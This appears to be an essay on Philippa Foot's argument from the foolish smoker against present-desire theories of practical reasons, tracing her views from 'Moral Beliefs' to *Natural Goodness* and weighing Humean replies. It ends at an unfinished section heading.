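# Philippa Foot's objection to present-desire theories of reasons, and whether practical rationality rests on the agent's good

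## Reasons, desires and Foot's changing views

Philippa Foot (1920–2010) was a British moral philosopher who taught at Somerville College, Oxford, and later at the University of California, Los Angeles. Many people know her only for the trolley problem, the puzzle about steering a runaway tram away from five people and into one. She spent far more of her career on whether everyone has reason to act morally, including people who care nothing for morality. She answered yes, then no, then yes again on new grounds, and she came to think she had relied on a mistaken assumption about where reasons come from.

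Some theories hold that a person's reasons for action depend on her desires, and one version counts only her present desires. Foot's objection to this version starts from the common judgment that it is foolish to wreck one's future for a passing whim, even if the whim is all one cares about at the time. If reasons came only from present desires, this judgment would be mistaken. Foot thought it was plainly right, and that the theory should therefore be rejected.

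### Reasons and rationality

Suppose a man gives up smoking because his girlfriend hates the smell. Her dislike moved him to quit, so philosophers call it his motivating reason. Smoking also causes lung cancer. That fact is a normative reason for him to quit, meaning that it counts in favour of quitting, whether or not he ever thought about it. Her dislike may be a normative reason too, since one fact can be both. Foot and the desire theorists disagree about normative reasons, so neither side can settle the dispute just by showing what moves people to act.

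A person can respond to a fact only if he has some awareness of it. Derek Parfit (2001) holds that reasons depend on the facts and rationality on the agent's beliefs, so someone with false beliefs can act rationally while doing what he has no reason to do. When he knows the relevant facts, what he has reason to do is also what it is rational for him to do. Foot's foolish people know the facts, and she criticizes them for giving those facts no weight.

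A promise to meet someone for lunch is a reason to go, and it remains a reason if a child falls ill that morning, although the illness outweighs it. Foot (2004), in *Rationality and Goodness*, calls such a reason pro tanto and contrasts it with a judgement of what it would be rational to do all things considered. She insists that moral considerations are pro tanto reasons like any others and are sometimes outweighed. The desire theorist's claim is about whether a consideration is a reason at all, before any weighing. On the present-desire theory, if the risk of cancer connects with nothing a smoker wants, it does not give him even a weak reason to stop.

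To call an act wicked is not necessarily to call it irrational. The Great Train Robbers, who held up an English mail train in 1963, did something wicked, but they planned it with care. In *Philippa Ruth Foot*, a memoir for the British Academy, Hursthouse (2012) notes that Foot accepted that common usage does not really allow us to call them "irrational". Conversely, plenty of people would call a heavy smoker who is unconcerned about his future silly, but hardly anyone would call him wicked. Foot changed her mind about whether the robbers' fault is also a fault in practical rationality, even if "irrational" is the wrong word for it. Such a fault is a failure to respond well in action to the reasons they have.

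### Present desires and lifelong interests

The present-desire theory holds that all of an agent's reasons for action depend on desires she has when she acts. The self-interest theory holds that a rational agent aims at her own good over her whole life, whatever she wants now. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* gives a stricter version of the present-desire theory, on which an agent has a reason for an intentional action if and only if the action fulfils one of her current desires or is a means to fulfilling one.

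The two theories usually have the same practical implications, because most people want their lives to go well. They differ about people who lack that concern. In *The Grammar of Goodness*, a 2002 interview with Voorhoeve (2009), Foot described a young smoker who says he does not care about the chance of lung cancer in twenty years' time. Suppose he means it, and that protecting his lungs would serve nothing else he wants now. The self-interest theorist says that he has a strong reason to stop and that his indifference is irrelevant, while the present-desire theorist has to say that the risk of cancer gives him no reason to stop.

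The theories can also disagree about someone who wants above all to help strangers, even if it leaves her much worse off. On the present-desire theory she has a reason to help them, but on the self-interest theory she has one only if helping benefits her in some way. A present-desire theorist therefore need not think that people are or should be selfish, which mattered a good deal to Foot in 1972.

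The appeal of the theory, despite its awkward result about the smoker, owes much to David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume held that reason is concerned with truth and falsehood. People use it to find out what the facts are and which means lead to which ends. On his view, because a preference does not represent anything as being so, it cannot be false, and it can conflict with reason only if it rests on a false belief. Hume therefore wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer one's own lesser good to one's greater good, even while acknowledging which is which. He could say that the smoker lacks a calm concern for the future that most people have, and that this is a fact about the man's passions and not an error in his thinking.

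Strictly, the remark is about what can conflict with reason, but later Humeans turned it into a theory of what gives people reasons. An intermediate step is instrumentalism, which Fehige defines in *Instrumentalism* as the doctrine that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends cannot. The present-desire theory adds that an agent's ends are whatever she now desires, and that nothing else could count in favour of an action.

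The link between reasons and motivation also makes present-desire theories attractive. If a fact is a reason for someone, it must be possible for her to act on it. But belief alone doesn't seem to move people to act. Two people may agree that a charity saves lives, and only the one who cares will send money. So it can seem that a fact is a reason only for someone with a desire that it engages. *Good Things*, in the London Review of Books, uses the charity example and puts the puzzle as a question: "how could reasons not involve desires?"

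The argument from motivation has a gap, though. Its first step requires only that the person could be moved, but its conclusion requires a desire that she already has. Someone who properly understands what lung cancer is like may start to care as a result. To close the gap, a desire theorist needs to show that such new concerns always come from old ones, which is a further claim about human psychology.

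### "Moral Beliefs": virtue pays

Foot began by opposing the view, prominent in Oxford after the war, that moral judgements express the speaker's attitudes. She told Voorhoeve that news of the concentration camps in 1945 had convinced her the view must be wrong, because on that view there would be no substance in telling a Nazi that "we are right, and you are wrong". In "Moral Beliefs" (1958–9) she argued that facts about human good and harm limit what can count as a moral judgement. She also held, in words Hursthouse quotes, that such judgements "give reasons for acting to each and every man".

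The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) describes how she tried to show that everyone has reason to cultivate the virtues, whatever he wants at present. She argued that everyone has reason to do what is in his own interest, and that having the virtues is in everyone's interest.

Foot supported the claim about interest with the example of bodily injury. An injury stops some part of the body from working properly, and people need working hands and eyes for almost anything they might want to do. A rational person might accept an injury for a large enough gain, but would not seek one for its own sake. Foot thought people need the virtues much as they need sound limbs. They pursue their ends among other people, who can help or get in the way, so everybody stands to gain from mutual respect and the keeping of promises.

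Justice is the difficult virtue for this argument, since cheating so often looks profitable. Thrasymachus makes this point in Plato's *Republic*, and Foot set out to refute him. She replied that we should assess the settled disposition to be just, rather than add up what a person loses by each just act. This disposition generally benefits the person who has it, even though it may occasionally demand great sacrifices, including his life.

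A present-desire theorist would challenge the first premise of this argument by asking why a person's interest should give him a reason if he does not care about it. Foot assumed that it does, so even in 1958 she did not hold a present-desire theory.

By 1961 Foot was becoming less confident about morality. In "Goodness and Choice" she connected judgements such as "a good pen" or "a good doctor" with the purposes people generally have. Hursthouse points to Foot's admission at the end of the paper that there may be people who could be given no reason for being good parents rather than bad ones.

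### 1972: morality and etiquette

Foot fully reversed her earlier view in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972). The title uses Immanuel Kant's terms. A hypothetical imperative prescribes an action as a means to something a person wants or because it serves his interests, while a categorical imperative prescribes an action regardless of his desires or interests. Foot observed that nearly everyone, including people who reject the rest of Kant's ethics, agrees with him that moral requirements are categorical. She set out to show that they had no good argument for this view.

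Foot started with the word "should". If we tell a traveller that he should take a certain train because we think he is going home, we take the advice back when we learn that he is going somewhere else. But we do not take back "you should not steal" when we learn that a thief likes stealing. This may seem to show that the moral "should" has an authority over people that the traveller's "should" lacks.

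Foot compares morality with etiquette to show that a "should" can apply to someone without giving him a reason to act. By the rules of etiquette, one should answer a third-person invitation in the third person, and nobody withdraws this "should" on learning that the recipient finds the rule silly. Similarly, a club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room does not apologise on hearing that the member resigns tomorrow. The "should" of manners and of club rules holds whatever a person wants, as the moral "should" does. Yet hardly anyone believes that etiquette by itself gives every person a reason to act.

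A year earlier, in *In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative*, Foot had put the point as a dilemma. Either people can create reasons just by making up any silly set of rules and attaching an unconditional "should", or an unconditional "should" does not always give reasons, and the defender of morality must explain why it does in the moral case. Foot looked for an explanation in talk of morality's "binding force" and "inescapability", but found only the feelings left by a strict moral upbringing. She compared this to someone who feels as if he is falling while knowing that he is not, where the feeling is real but is no evidence that he is falling.

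Foot concluded that the man who rejects morality "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". She thought he need not be irrational either. In her view, a man acts irrationally when he works against himself, by doing something likely to be "disadvantageous" to him or to get in the way of his ends, and immoral actions need not do this.

The paper's etiquette comparison is a good argument that the unconditional form of moral language does not prove that everyone has reason to be moral. But it does not show that some people lack such a reason. To show that, Foot relied on an account of irrational action that she did not defend and later gave up.

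Foot did not mean to belittle morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that she still thought facts about human life fix what counts as moral, and that she never reduced morality to convention. She also denied that people without categorical imperatives must be selfish. Kant had supposed that all action not done from duty aims at one's own pleasure or happiness, and Foot thought this was false. A man may care about other people's suffering and want, for its own sake, to relieve it. Foot suggested that moral people might think of themselves as volunteers banded together against injustice. She remarked that the citizens of Leningrad held out through the siege without worrying that only their shared devotion to the city stood between them and the German army.

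### Self-interest in the 1972 papers

In her 1972 paper, Foot adopted the present-desire theory at most for moral reasons, although it is easy to read her as adopting it for all reasons. The evidence is partly in her footnotes. Kant believed that everyone necessarily desires his own happiness, so for him any advice about a person's interests was also advice about something the person wants. Foot declined to commit herself to that belief, and she listed "Because x is in your interest you should do y" as a separate form of hypothetical imperative, alongside the forms that mention wants. Her account of irrational action likewise covers both what is disadvantageous and what frustrates the agent's ends. In another footnote she withdrew the claim in "Moral Beliefs" that virtue must benefit the agent, but added that she believed the rest of that article could stand, including the premise that everyone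 has reason to do what is in his interest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly reads her as holding, even in this period, that considerations of self-interest always provide reasons, whatever one desires. In a companion page, Hacker-Wright (2026), in *Notes to Philippa Foot*, adds that the philosopher Michael Smith took himself to be correcting Foot when he argued that claims about normative reasons cannot all be hypothetical imperatives, and that Foot in fact agreed with him. ("Hypothetical" here has the narrower sense of depending on the agent's purposes. In Foot's own broad use, advice based on interest is hypothetical as well.)

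The evidence for this reading is mixed, but the footnotes of 1972 make it the more likely one. "Disadvantageous" might only describe one way of defeating one's own purposes, in which case disadvantage would matter because people want to avoid it. In the 1971 lecture Foot also mentioned prudence alongside etiquette, as a system to which an "ought" might belong, and denied that there is any free-standing sense in which a man ought to have ends other than his own. But she never invited her audience to shrug at prudence as she invited them to shrug at third-person replies, and in the same lecture she described practical reasoning as resting on what a man wants or on what "it is in his interest to have". She gave no argument, however, for treating an agent's own interests differently from other people's. If a person's future health gives him a reason to act even though he does not care about it,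 it is hard to see why another person's health could not.

In 1972 Foot also published *Reasons for Action and Desires*, which Hursthouse calls "rather tentative" and cites as a place where Foot explicitly abandons the view that moral judgements give reasons to everyone. Hursthouse reports no similar change in Foot's view of self-interest.

### The "more or less Humean" confession and the late work

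Foot's later descriptions of her position seem at first to contradict this. In *Does moral subjectivism rest on a mistake?* (2000), a reprint of a 1995 article, she looked back on her failed attempts to show that acting justly is rational. In a passage reproduced in *Furthering Philippa Foot*, an online forum discussion, she attributed this failure to having held "a more or less Humean theory of reasons for action" and having taken it for granted that reasons must rest on the agent's desires. In 2002 she told Voorhoeve that in the 1972 article she had been "brash enough to say that reasons were desire-dependent".

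The conflict is smaller than it looks. Foot's confession is exact about moral reasons, which were what she was discussing when she made it. The words "more or less" also leave room for the exception, because in her late work she used "Humean" and related terms broadly. In *Rationality and Goodness* she calls both the present-desire theory and the self-interest theory instrumentalist, and reports that her friend Warren Quinn labelled both neo-Humean. In that broad sense, someone who bases all reasons on the agent's desires or interests is a Humean, as Foot was in 1972. She gives her most careful description of the old article in the same essay, where she says that she had denied the rationality of just action "when opposed both to prudence and desire". She would not have needed to mention prudence if she had thought that desire was the only source of reasons. The remark to Voorhoeve is best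 taken as conversational shorthand.

In the 1990s, Foot gave up the idea that desire and self-interest together supply all reasons. Philosophers had started from a theory of practical rationality and tried to fit justice into it. Following a suggestion of Quinn's, Foot proposed in *Rationality and Virtue* to "turn this problem on its head" by starting from the goodness of just action and rejecting any theory of rationality that could not accommodate it. In *Natural Goodness* (2001) she connected this with the goodness that a living thing has as a member of its kind. *Foot's Natural Goodness and the Good of Nature* (2002) quotes her proposal that we see goodness "as setting a necessary condition of practical rationality".

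On Foot's late view, desires and self-interest still give reasons, but neither has a privileged position. According to Philosophy Experiments' *The Natural*, an interview piece, she saw no logical reason why a person's own interest should be more of a reason for him to act than the needs of a child. She also dropped the comparison with etiquette, as Women in Parenthesis (2021) notes in an article for teachers, and stopped treating the word "irrational" as decisive. When Voorhoeve asked about a cool, calculating man who cares nothing for morality, now or later, she agreed that "irrational" might not be the right word for him. She still considered him "defective" because he failed to recognise and act on something that is a reason.

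Foot's opinion about the smoker hardly changed. According to an Oxford University Press summary of her late view, a person who gives up smoking recognises a reason we all have to be concerned for our future, and he need not have an underlying desire for a healthy old age. She could have said nearly the same in 1958 or 1972, but by 2001 she was using the verdict on people like him as evidence against the present-desire theory.

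## The argument from foolish behaviour

Foot makes this argument in a few sentences of the fourth chapter of *Natural Goodness*. She observed that many people think someone who knowingly risks his future health for a trivial pleasure is "behaving foolishly, and therefore not well" (quoted in Gorevan 2009, *Philippa Foot's 'Natural Goodness'*). They also think that he has a reason to stop. A present-desire theory can't account for this reason if he wants nothing now that stopping would help him get. Yet people who see this difficulty don't doubt that the behaviour is foolish. In Foot's words, we "hang onto the evaluation and shape our theory of reasons accordingly" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

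Foot used this example to show that Warren Quinn's proposal, which she had just endorsed, is less strange than it sounds. Quinn held that a theory of practical rationality must fit our judgements about good action, and Foot pointed out that we already treat imprudence in this way. The passage describes what many people do when a theory conflicts with a judgement, so it counts against the present-desire theory only if they are right to do it.

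### The premises

Suppose a man of twenty smokes heavily. He knows what smoking does to the lungs, he gets only mild enjoyment from it, and he could stop without much trouble. He does not care now about what will happen to him in his forties, and nothing else he wants now would go better if he stopped. Foot's argument about him has three premises and a conclusion:

1. He acts foolishly.
2. Someone who acts foolishly fails to act on a reason he has.
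3. None of his present desires supplies this reason.
4. So some reasons do not depend on the agent's present desires.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and a single reason of this kind is enough to refute the present-desire theory.

The argument also works with a weaker claim than the ordinary verdict on the smoker. Foot can allow that his enjoyment gives him some reason to smoke, and that people may care less about the distant future than about next week. She told Voorhoeve that it is hard to deny that people who start smoking care too little about their future health to count as fully rational. On the present-desire theory, the risk of cancer gives this smoker no reason not to smoke, so the theory is false if that risk counts even slightly against his smoking.

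Foot derived the second premise from her account of the will. She told Voorhoeve that someone with a virtue is disposed to treat certain considerations as reasons, and that a vice is a defect in a person's will. She counted failing to look after oneself among these defects, although most people would not call it a moral fault. Chabada (2023), in *Selected Metaethical Aspects of Philippa Foot's Moral Philosophy*, quotes her view that acting badly is always "contrary to practical reason". Foot therefore began with the judgement that the smoker acts badly, and inferred from it that he has a reason to act differently.

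The third premise is true by stipulation. Desire theorists often object to the example by appealing to what the smoker would want if he thought clearly, or to what he will want later. They thereby accept the verdict on him and look for a desire that explains it. A more stubborn Humean accepts the example as described and disputes the first two premises.

This Humean can exploit an ambiguity in "foolish". Foot uses the word for action that is contrary to practical reason because it neglects the agent's own important interests. In that sense the second premise is true almost by definition, but anyone who thinks the smoker has no reason to stop will deny the first. In everyday speech "foolish" may mean little more than "silly". Nearly everyone will agree the smoker is silly, but in this sense the second premise needs an argument. Foot must find one sense of the word in which both premises are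 true.

### Is the smoker foolish?

Some Humeans deny that the smoker is irrational. Fehige sums up instrumentalism as *de finibus non est disputandum*, "there is no disputing about ends". On this view, an end is open to rational criticism only if it gets in the way of the person's other ends. The smoker's ends do not conflict, because he wants to smoke now and does not mind what happens later. An instrumentalist can therefore say that he has unusual ends and pursues them efficiently. *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons* (MacIntosh 2001) describes a desire theory on which what makes an action rational can vary between people, and within one person over time. On such a theory, prudence is rational only for people whose desires make it so.

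This answer is consistent, but it is hard to believe when applied to particular people. In the 2002 interview, Voorhoeve was defending a conception of rationality tied to what a person cares about, and Foot asked him whether her indifferent young smoker acts contrary to practical rationality. Voorhoeve replied that it depended on whether the smoker was consistently indifferent to his future. This would allow Voorhoeve to criticize a smoker who also pays into a pension. Foot then asked about a young person who cares about being well dressed at forty but not about being healthy at forty. Voorhoeve accepted that this person was consistent, but still wanted to say that the person failed to recognize something he should. When Foot asked where this "should" came from, Voorhoeve suggested that it would be normal to care. He soon doubted this, because an uncommon way of life can still be a rational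 choice. In the end he agreed that he was conflicted.

Voorhoeve was resisting Foot's view, so his reaction suggests that a person can find the smoker foolish without first rejecting the desire theory, though it is only one philosopher's reaction. The example also has a flaw. If a man now wants to look elegant at forty, that present desire gives him a reason not to be in a cancer ward at forty. For the case to work as Foot intends, he must fall ill after the last time at which he now wants to look elegant, and he still seems foolish in that version.

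A more serious worry is that when a philosopher stipulates that a smoker has no concern about cancer, we may go on judging the familiar kind of smoker without noticing. Nearly every smoker who claims not to care about cancer does care a little, or would start to if a friend fell ill, and we learned to use the word "foolish" for smokers like these.

But if our verdict depended on the smoker having some hidden concern, we ought to withdraw it once we were convinced he had none, and we don't. In Philosophy Experiments' interview piece, Foot's example is a teenager who says "I don't care now" when someone tells him not to start smoking. Few people would conclude that he had no reason to listen. Most would worry about him more, because his indifference seems to be part of what is wrong.

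Foot listed a book by Allan Gibbard among the works whose account of moral judgement she opposed, but he too counts smoking's health effects and addictiveness as reasons not to start. He uses them to explain what he means by a reason to do something, and contrasts them with one person's reason for starting, that it would freak out her parents, which may not be a reason to start at all. He does not say whether the health effects would be reasons for someone with no interest in her health, so his example doesn't settle the dispute.

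The first premise is hard to deny in its everyday sense, so a Humean does better to agree that the smoker is foolish but deny that he therefore has a reason to stop.

### Foolish without a reason

Foot's own 1972 paper helps the Humean here, because it distinguishes falling short of a standard from neglecting a reason. The villain in that paper is wicked whatever he wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly points out that a guest who ignores the rules of etiquette is gauche whatever her purposes are.

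A Humean can treat prudence in the same way. The smoker is foolish because he falls short of the standard of prudence, but it does not follow that he has a reason to be prudent. Hume could have said this, since he counted prudence among the qualities people admire for their usefulness to the person who has them, but denied that it is contrary to reason to prefer one's own lesser good.

Bernard Williams gave the general form of this reply. His *Internal and external reasons* starts from the simplest desire-based model, on which a person has a reason to do something if and only if doing it would serve one of his desires. Williams called this model "sub-Humean", because Hume's own views were more complicated, and replaced it with a subtler one that still ties reasons to the agent's existing motivations. He accepted that we can sensibly call a person without the relevant motivation selfish, cruel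 or imprudent. He objected only to the further claim that this person has a reason he is ignoring.

Foot's appeals to ordinary language do not answer Williams. She told her interviewer that the teenager is wrong to reject our "ought", because he does have a reason to stop smoking. We don't take back "you ought not to smoke" on hearing that he does not care, but this doesn't show that he has a reason to stop. The club secretary in Foot's 1972 paper doesn't take back his "should" either, and Foot did not think this showed that the departing member has a reason to obey.

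In the interview Voorhoeve also asked whether "silly" is a word that points to a defect, and Foot replied, "Absolutely." But "gauche" points to a defect too, and Foot needs silliness to be a defect in practical rationality in particular. She believed it was, because she thought practical rationality was the same thing as wisdom, and folly is the opposite of wisdom. On her account, a wise person knows both the means to various ends and what those ends are worth. A Humean will not accept the second part, since instrumentalism leaves no room for knowledge of what ends are worth. So the appeal to wisdom explains Foot's position but gives an opponent no reason to adopt it.

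Better evidence comes from comparing "gauche" with "foolish". To call someone gauche is to say that her behaviour does not fit a code of manners, and she may have excellent reasons for that. To call her foolish, short-sighted or unwise is to criticize her decision. It sounds natural to say "It was gauche of her, but she had no reason at all to do anything else." If we replace "gauche" with "foolish", the speaker seems to change her mind halfway through. This difference gives some support to the claim that a foolish person is neglecting a reason.

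The argument is not conclusive. A Humean could say that the sentence about folly sounds odd only because we normally assume that people care about their future, and so expect a foolish person to have a reason to act differently. Many people also hear the same oddity in "It was wicked, but he had no reason not to do it." In 1972 Foot thought that those people were mistaken. Anyone who trusts the oddity in the case of folly but dismisses it in the case of wickedness ought to explain the difference, and Foot never did. In her late work she treated both faults as failures to act on reasons, and she told Voorhoeve that it is very hard to find a conception of practical rationality that includes prudence but leaves out justice and charity. A thoroughgoing Humean says that neither fault need be a failure to act on reasons.

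People sometimes object that "foolish" does not mean "irrational". They are right about one common use of "irrational". Michael Smith explains that when Hume allows us to call an action irrational, we are criticizing only the beliefs that led to it. The smoker's beliefs are all true, so the smoker is not irrational in this sense. But Foot's argument requires only that there is a reason to stop smoking and that the smoker fails to act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Foot's verdict as a judgement that such a person behaves irrationally, but her own word, "foolishly", is safer. She could give up "irrational" for the smoker, much as she gave it up for the man who cares nothing for morality, without affecting her argument.

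Voorhoeve had a related objection. If someone chooses poor means to his own ends, we can show him his mistake by appealing to things he already accepts, but we can't do this with someone who does not see his future health as a reason. Voorhoeve asked what conception of practical rationality could cover two such different failures. Foot replied, relying on her theory of natural goodness, that human beings need both to take effective means and to recognize relevant reasons. Voorhoeve also felt that telling people what they ought to find important sounds like preaching. Foot cheerfully agreed, and said that there is good preaching as well as bad.

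Voorhoeve is right that the two failures differ, and the difference explains why arguing with the smoker is so frustrating. But someone can be overlooking something even if we can't persuade him from premises he accepts. A man who refuses to count anything as evidence against a conspiracy theory he believes is equally hard to argue with, yet we don't usually conclude that he has no reason to doubt it.

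### Keeping the judgement and changing the theory

Foot still has to explain why the judgement about the smoker should take priority over the present-desire theory. In *Natural Goodness* she called that theory "preconceived", as though people had settled on it before looking at the cases. She took the same approach to morality in *Rationality and Goodness*, where she wrote that if a theory makes a good action look dubiously rational, "so much the worse" for the theory.

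Foot's approach has some merit. Parfit argues that the concept of a reason cannot be explained in other terms, because "counts in favour of" is only another way of saying "gives a reason for". Gibbard agrees that no straightforward analysis of the concept will work. If they are right, nobody can establish the present-desire theory by definition. It is a general claim about which facts count in favour of which actions, and we have to test it against our judgements about particular actions. Philosophers test theories this way in other areas too. Most would reject a theory of knowledge that implied that nobody knows her own name.

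Firm judgements can be wrong, however. In 1972 Foot herself explained the common conviction that everyone has reason to be moral as the result of a strict upbringing. She anticipated the reply that people do call moral considerations reasons, and answered in a footnote that to say this is "blatantly to ignore the problem". A Humean could give the same answer about prudence. Adults tell children to brush their teeth and wear a coat at least as early as they tell them to keep promises. If strict teaching can make people imagine moral reasons that do not exist, it might also make them imagine prudential ones.

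Foot therefore cannot rely on a rule that firm judgements always defeat theories. It is more reasonable to compare the support for the judgement with the support for the theory. Defenders of the present-desire theory usually appeal to the argument from motivation, which has a gap, and to Hume's point that preferences cannot be false. But facts may still count against acting on a preference that cannot be false. The judgement that the smoker is foolish, however, is widely shared, and we still hold it when we learn how little he cares.

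The point about upbringing does little by itself to weaken the judgement either. Most people also learned their multiplication tables through strict teaching, which would be a reason to doubt the tables only if the teachers would have taught them whether or not they were true. A Humean would have to show something similar about prudence. Until then it seems reasonable to keep the judgement, though a better argument for the present-desire theory could change that.

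Foot's first two premises together imply that the smoker has a reason, which the Humean denies. The Humean may therefore accuse her of begging the question, but every counterexample contradicts the theory it is meant to refute. Someone who reports a black swan contradicts the claim that all swans are white, but she would beg the question only if her sole ground for calling the bird black were her belief that not all swans are white.

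People have independent grounds for calling the smoker foolish in the everyday sense. Voorhoeve was drawn to that judgement even while arguing for the other side. It is less clear that people have independent grounds for thinking that a foolish person always neglects a reason. The Philosophy Experiments piece describes a similar worry about another of Foot's arguments, in which she infers from the fact that children are born helpless that we ought to look after them. A philosopher who thinks that no "ought" follows from facts alone may see this as a denial of his principle, not a counterexample to it. The smoker argument is stronger because it starts from an evaluation that most of her opponents share. But if a Humean denies that folly involves neglecting a reason, Foot can offer little at this stage beyond the way people talk.

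The argument should carry weight with someone who has not yet chosen a theory and thinks the smoker has a reason to stop. It will not persuade a Humean who has thought about the case and accepts the consequences, but it does show how much he is accepting on the basis of two incomplete arguments. He has to say that a doctor who tells this smoker about lung cancer has mentioned nothing that counts in favour of stopping.

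Foot added a qualification in a note to *Does moral subjectivism rest on a mistake?*, where she imagined other rational beings who find it impossible to think calmly about their own future. They might have invented a "buddy system", in which each has someone else to look out for him. Presumably it would not be foolish for one of these beings to leave worries about his lungs to his buddy. Foot remarked that human beings would find such an arrangement extremely inconvenient, except when bringing up small children.

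So Foot did not think that every possible rational being must look after its own future. She was talking about what human beings need, and people can need something that most of them neglect. Smoking would still be bad for the lungs in a town where everyone smoked. Her view therefore does not confirm Voorhoeve's first suggestion, that we call the smoker foolish only because he is not normal for a human being, though a Humean might think it does.

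### Stopping for a reason

Suppose a woman who knows the same facts as the smoker gives up cigarettes, and explains that smoking causes cancer. A desire theorist will say that her explanation is incomplete and has to end with something she wants, such as a healthy old age. Foot asked why it has to end there. In a sentence that Chabada quotes, she wrote, "Recognition of a reason gives the rational person a goal." The woman sees that the danger is a reason to stop, and this gives her the goal of protecting her health.

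It would be strange to deny that the woman wants to be healthy when she is older, and Foot does not have to deny it. Thomas Nagel had explained why in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), which distinguished motivated from unmotivated desires. Thirst is usually unmotivated. It simply arises, and then we look for water. The desire to visit the dentist is usually motivated. A person notices that a tooth is decaying and makes an appointment, and from then on we can truly say that she wants to see the dentist. Her reason for wanting to is the decaying tooth.

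A desire theorist may reply that her wish to see the dentist comes from an unmotivated desire to avoid toothache. That is probably true here, but Nagel thought that a motivated desire need not come from another desire. If someone pursues a goal intentionally, we can say that she wants to achieve it, whatever led her to pursue it. John McDowell made a similar point in a 1978 article responding to Foot's account of moral requirements, and Foot later cited the article in her notes. We can say that the woman wants a healthy old age because she acts on the reason she sees to protect her health. It would then be circular to say that the reason comes from the desire, since she has the desire because she recognized the reason.

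If we can ascribe a desire to everyone who acts intentionally, such desires also do not help the present-desire theory. Everyone who chooses to do something wants, in this sense, to do it, so if that were enough for a reason, everyone would have a reason to do whatever he chose. Foot noticed the problem in *Rationality and Goodness* when she discussed a man who chose death over serving in the SS. To call his choice rational simply because he preferred it would "affix practical rationality automatically to actual choices".

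The Humean can still ask why the woman stopped and the man did not, since they both know the facts. In "The Humean Theory of Motivation" (1987), which Foot also cites, Michael Smith argued that anyone who has a goal must have a desire. A belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas a person with a goal is disposed to make the world fit that goal, and no belief alone could dispose her to do that. So the woman must have a desire that the man lacks, perhaps a very general desire to look after herself, which she had long before she thought about smoking.

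Foot would say that the woman recognizes the danger as a reason and the man does not. This answer is incomplete, because some people recognize the reason and smoke anyway. But Foot's claim was about what recognition does for "the rational person", and people who see a good reason and ignore it are to that extent not rational. Chabada accordingly describes Foot as an externalist about motivation, meaning that she does not think judging what one should do guarantees the motivation to do it.

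Suppose the Humean is right that nobody gives up smoking without already having some general concern for herself. This would show that people need such a concern to respond to the danger, but not that the concern makes the danger a reason. Similarly, a driver needs working eyes to respond to a child in the road, but her eyesight does not give her the reason to brake.

Foot's account of the woman who stops answers one argument that the man could not have a reason to stop. It shows that people may be unable to act without desires even though their reasons do not come from those desires. It does not prove that the man has a reason to stop.

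### What the conclusion leaves open

If the argument about the smoker is sound, at least one reason does not depend on the agent's present desires, so the present-desire theory is false. Present desires may still provide many reasons. In one of Foot's examples from 1972, a man should warm the jug because he wants his coffee hot. If he stopped caring about the temperature of his coffee, he would have no reason to warm it, and this is consistent with the argument about the smoker.

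The argument also does not establish whether the smoker's reason comes from his own good over his whole life, from desires he will have when he is forty, or from what human beings need. A self-interest theorist will agree with Foot that the smoker has a reason to stop, and can use her argument against the present-desire theory without accepting anything else in *Natural Goodness*.

Some of the philosophers Foot spent her career opposing could accept the conclusion too. Expressivists such as Gibbard hold that a person who makes a judgement about reasons expresses her own state of mind. An expressivist can firmly oppose smoking by people who don't care about their health, and express this by saying that they have a reason to stop, regardless of what they want. So the argument does not settle what we are doing when we say that someone has a reason, a question Foot cared about a great deal.

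The argument also does not show that anyone has a reason to be moral. Foot could probably have accepted it in 1972, when she still denied that everyone has reason to be just, and the case of the smoker does not show that she was wrong about justice. To show that, she also had to claim that a theory of reasons must fit our judgements about just and unjust actions.

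## Whether informed, standing or future desires explain foolishness

Few desire theorists are as stubborn as the Humean who denies that the smoker has any reason to stop. Most accept that he has one and say that some desire of his supplies it, though perhaps not a desire he would mention if asked. They disagree about which desires count:

- On the simplest view, an agent's reasons come only from the desires she now feels.
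- A more generous view also counts her standing desires, which she has now but may not be feeling or thinking about.
- On the informed-desire theory, her reasons depend on what she would want now if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned clearly.
- Some philosophers also count the desires she will have later.

If only present desires give reasons, Foot's indifferent smoker has no reason to stop. Views that also count informed, standing or future desires can explain why many smokers are foolish. Foot's argument depends on whether these views can also explain the folly of someone who knows all the facts and still does not care.

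### An example with numbers

Suppose Clare, who is twenty-five, is deciding whether to smoke for another year. The pleasure is worth 10 to her. Twenty years later the smoking will make her ill, which will cost her 100 in the same units. (Anyone who dislikes the certainty can treat 100 as the cost of a worse illness multiplied by its probability.) Clare knows all this, but the illness is a long way off, and she gives it only a fraction of the weight she would give it if it were about to begin. If that fraction is w, then smoking is worth this much to her, as she now sees things:

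10 − 100w

This is negative only if w is above 0.1, so a theory that takes Clare's present concerns as they are implies that smoking is foolish only in that case. If w is 0.5, smoking comes to −40, and the theory agrees with common sense. If w is 0.05, it comes to +5, and the theory implies that she has most reason to smoke. On the self-interest theory, her present concerns make no difference. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, explains that when we ask what would be best for someone, a later event may count for less if it is less likely, but never merely because it is later. So w is 1, and smoking comes to −90.

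These numbers help answer the worry that smokers who care nothing about their health are too rare for us to trust our judgements about them. When w is 0.05, Clare cares a little about her health, and on the present-desire theory she is still right to smoke. Most people who think the indifferent smoker foolish would think her foolish too, and smokers like her are not rare.

A very small difference in Clare's concern can also change the verdict. Suppose her concern for an event falls by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. If it falls by 10 per cent a year, then w is about 0.12 after twenty years, and smoking is foolish. If it falls by 11 per cent, w is about 0.097, and she does well to smoke. Any theory that weighs harms against benefits has a threshold, but on the self-interest theory smoking becomes foolish once the harm of the illness exceeds 10, which depends on how bad the illness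 is rather than on how little Clare minds.

Many people's concern for the future is less regular than this. In a paper on rationality and time, Parfit (1984) imagines deciding to wrench a plaster off his leg in five minutes, because a moment's agony seems better than easing it off hair by hair. When the moment comes, he changes his mind. A desire theorist might criticise people for this instability. But if Clare's concern falls by the same percentage every year, she can smoke without ever changing her mind in this way, because the weights she gives to nearer and later events grow in the same proportion as they approach.

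### Standing desires

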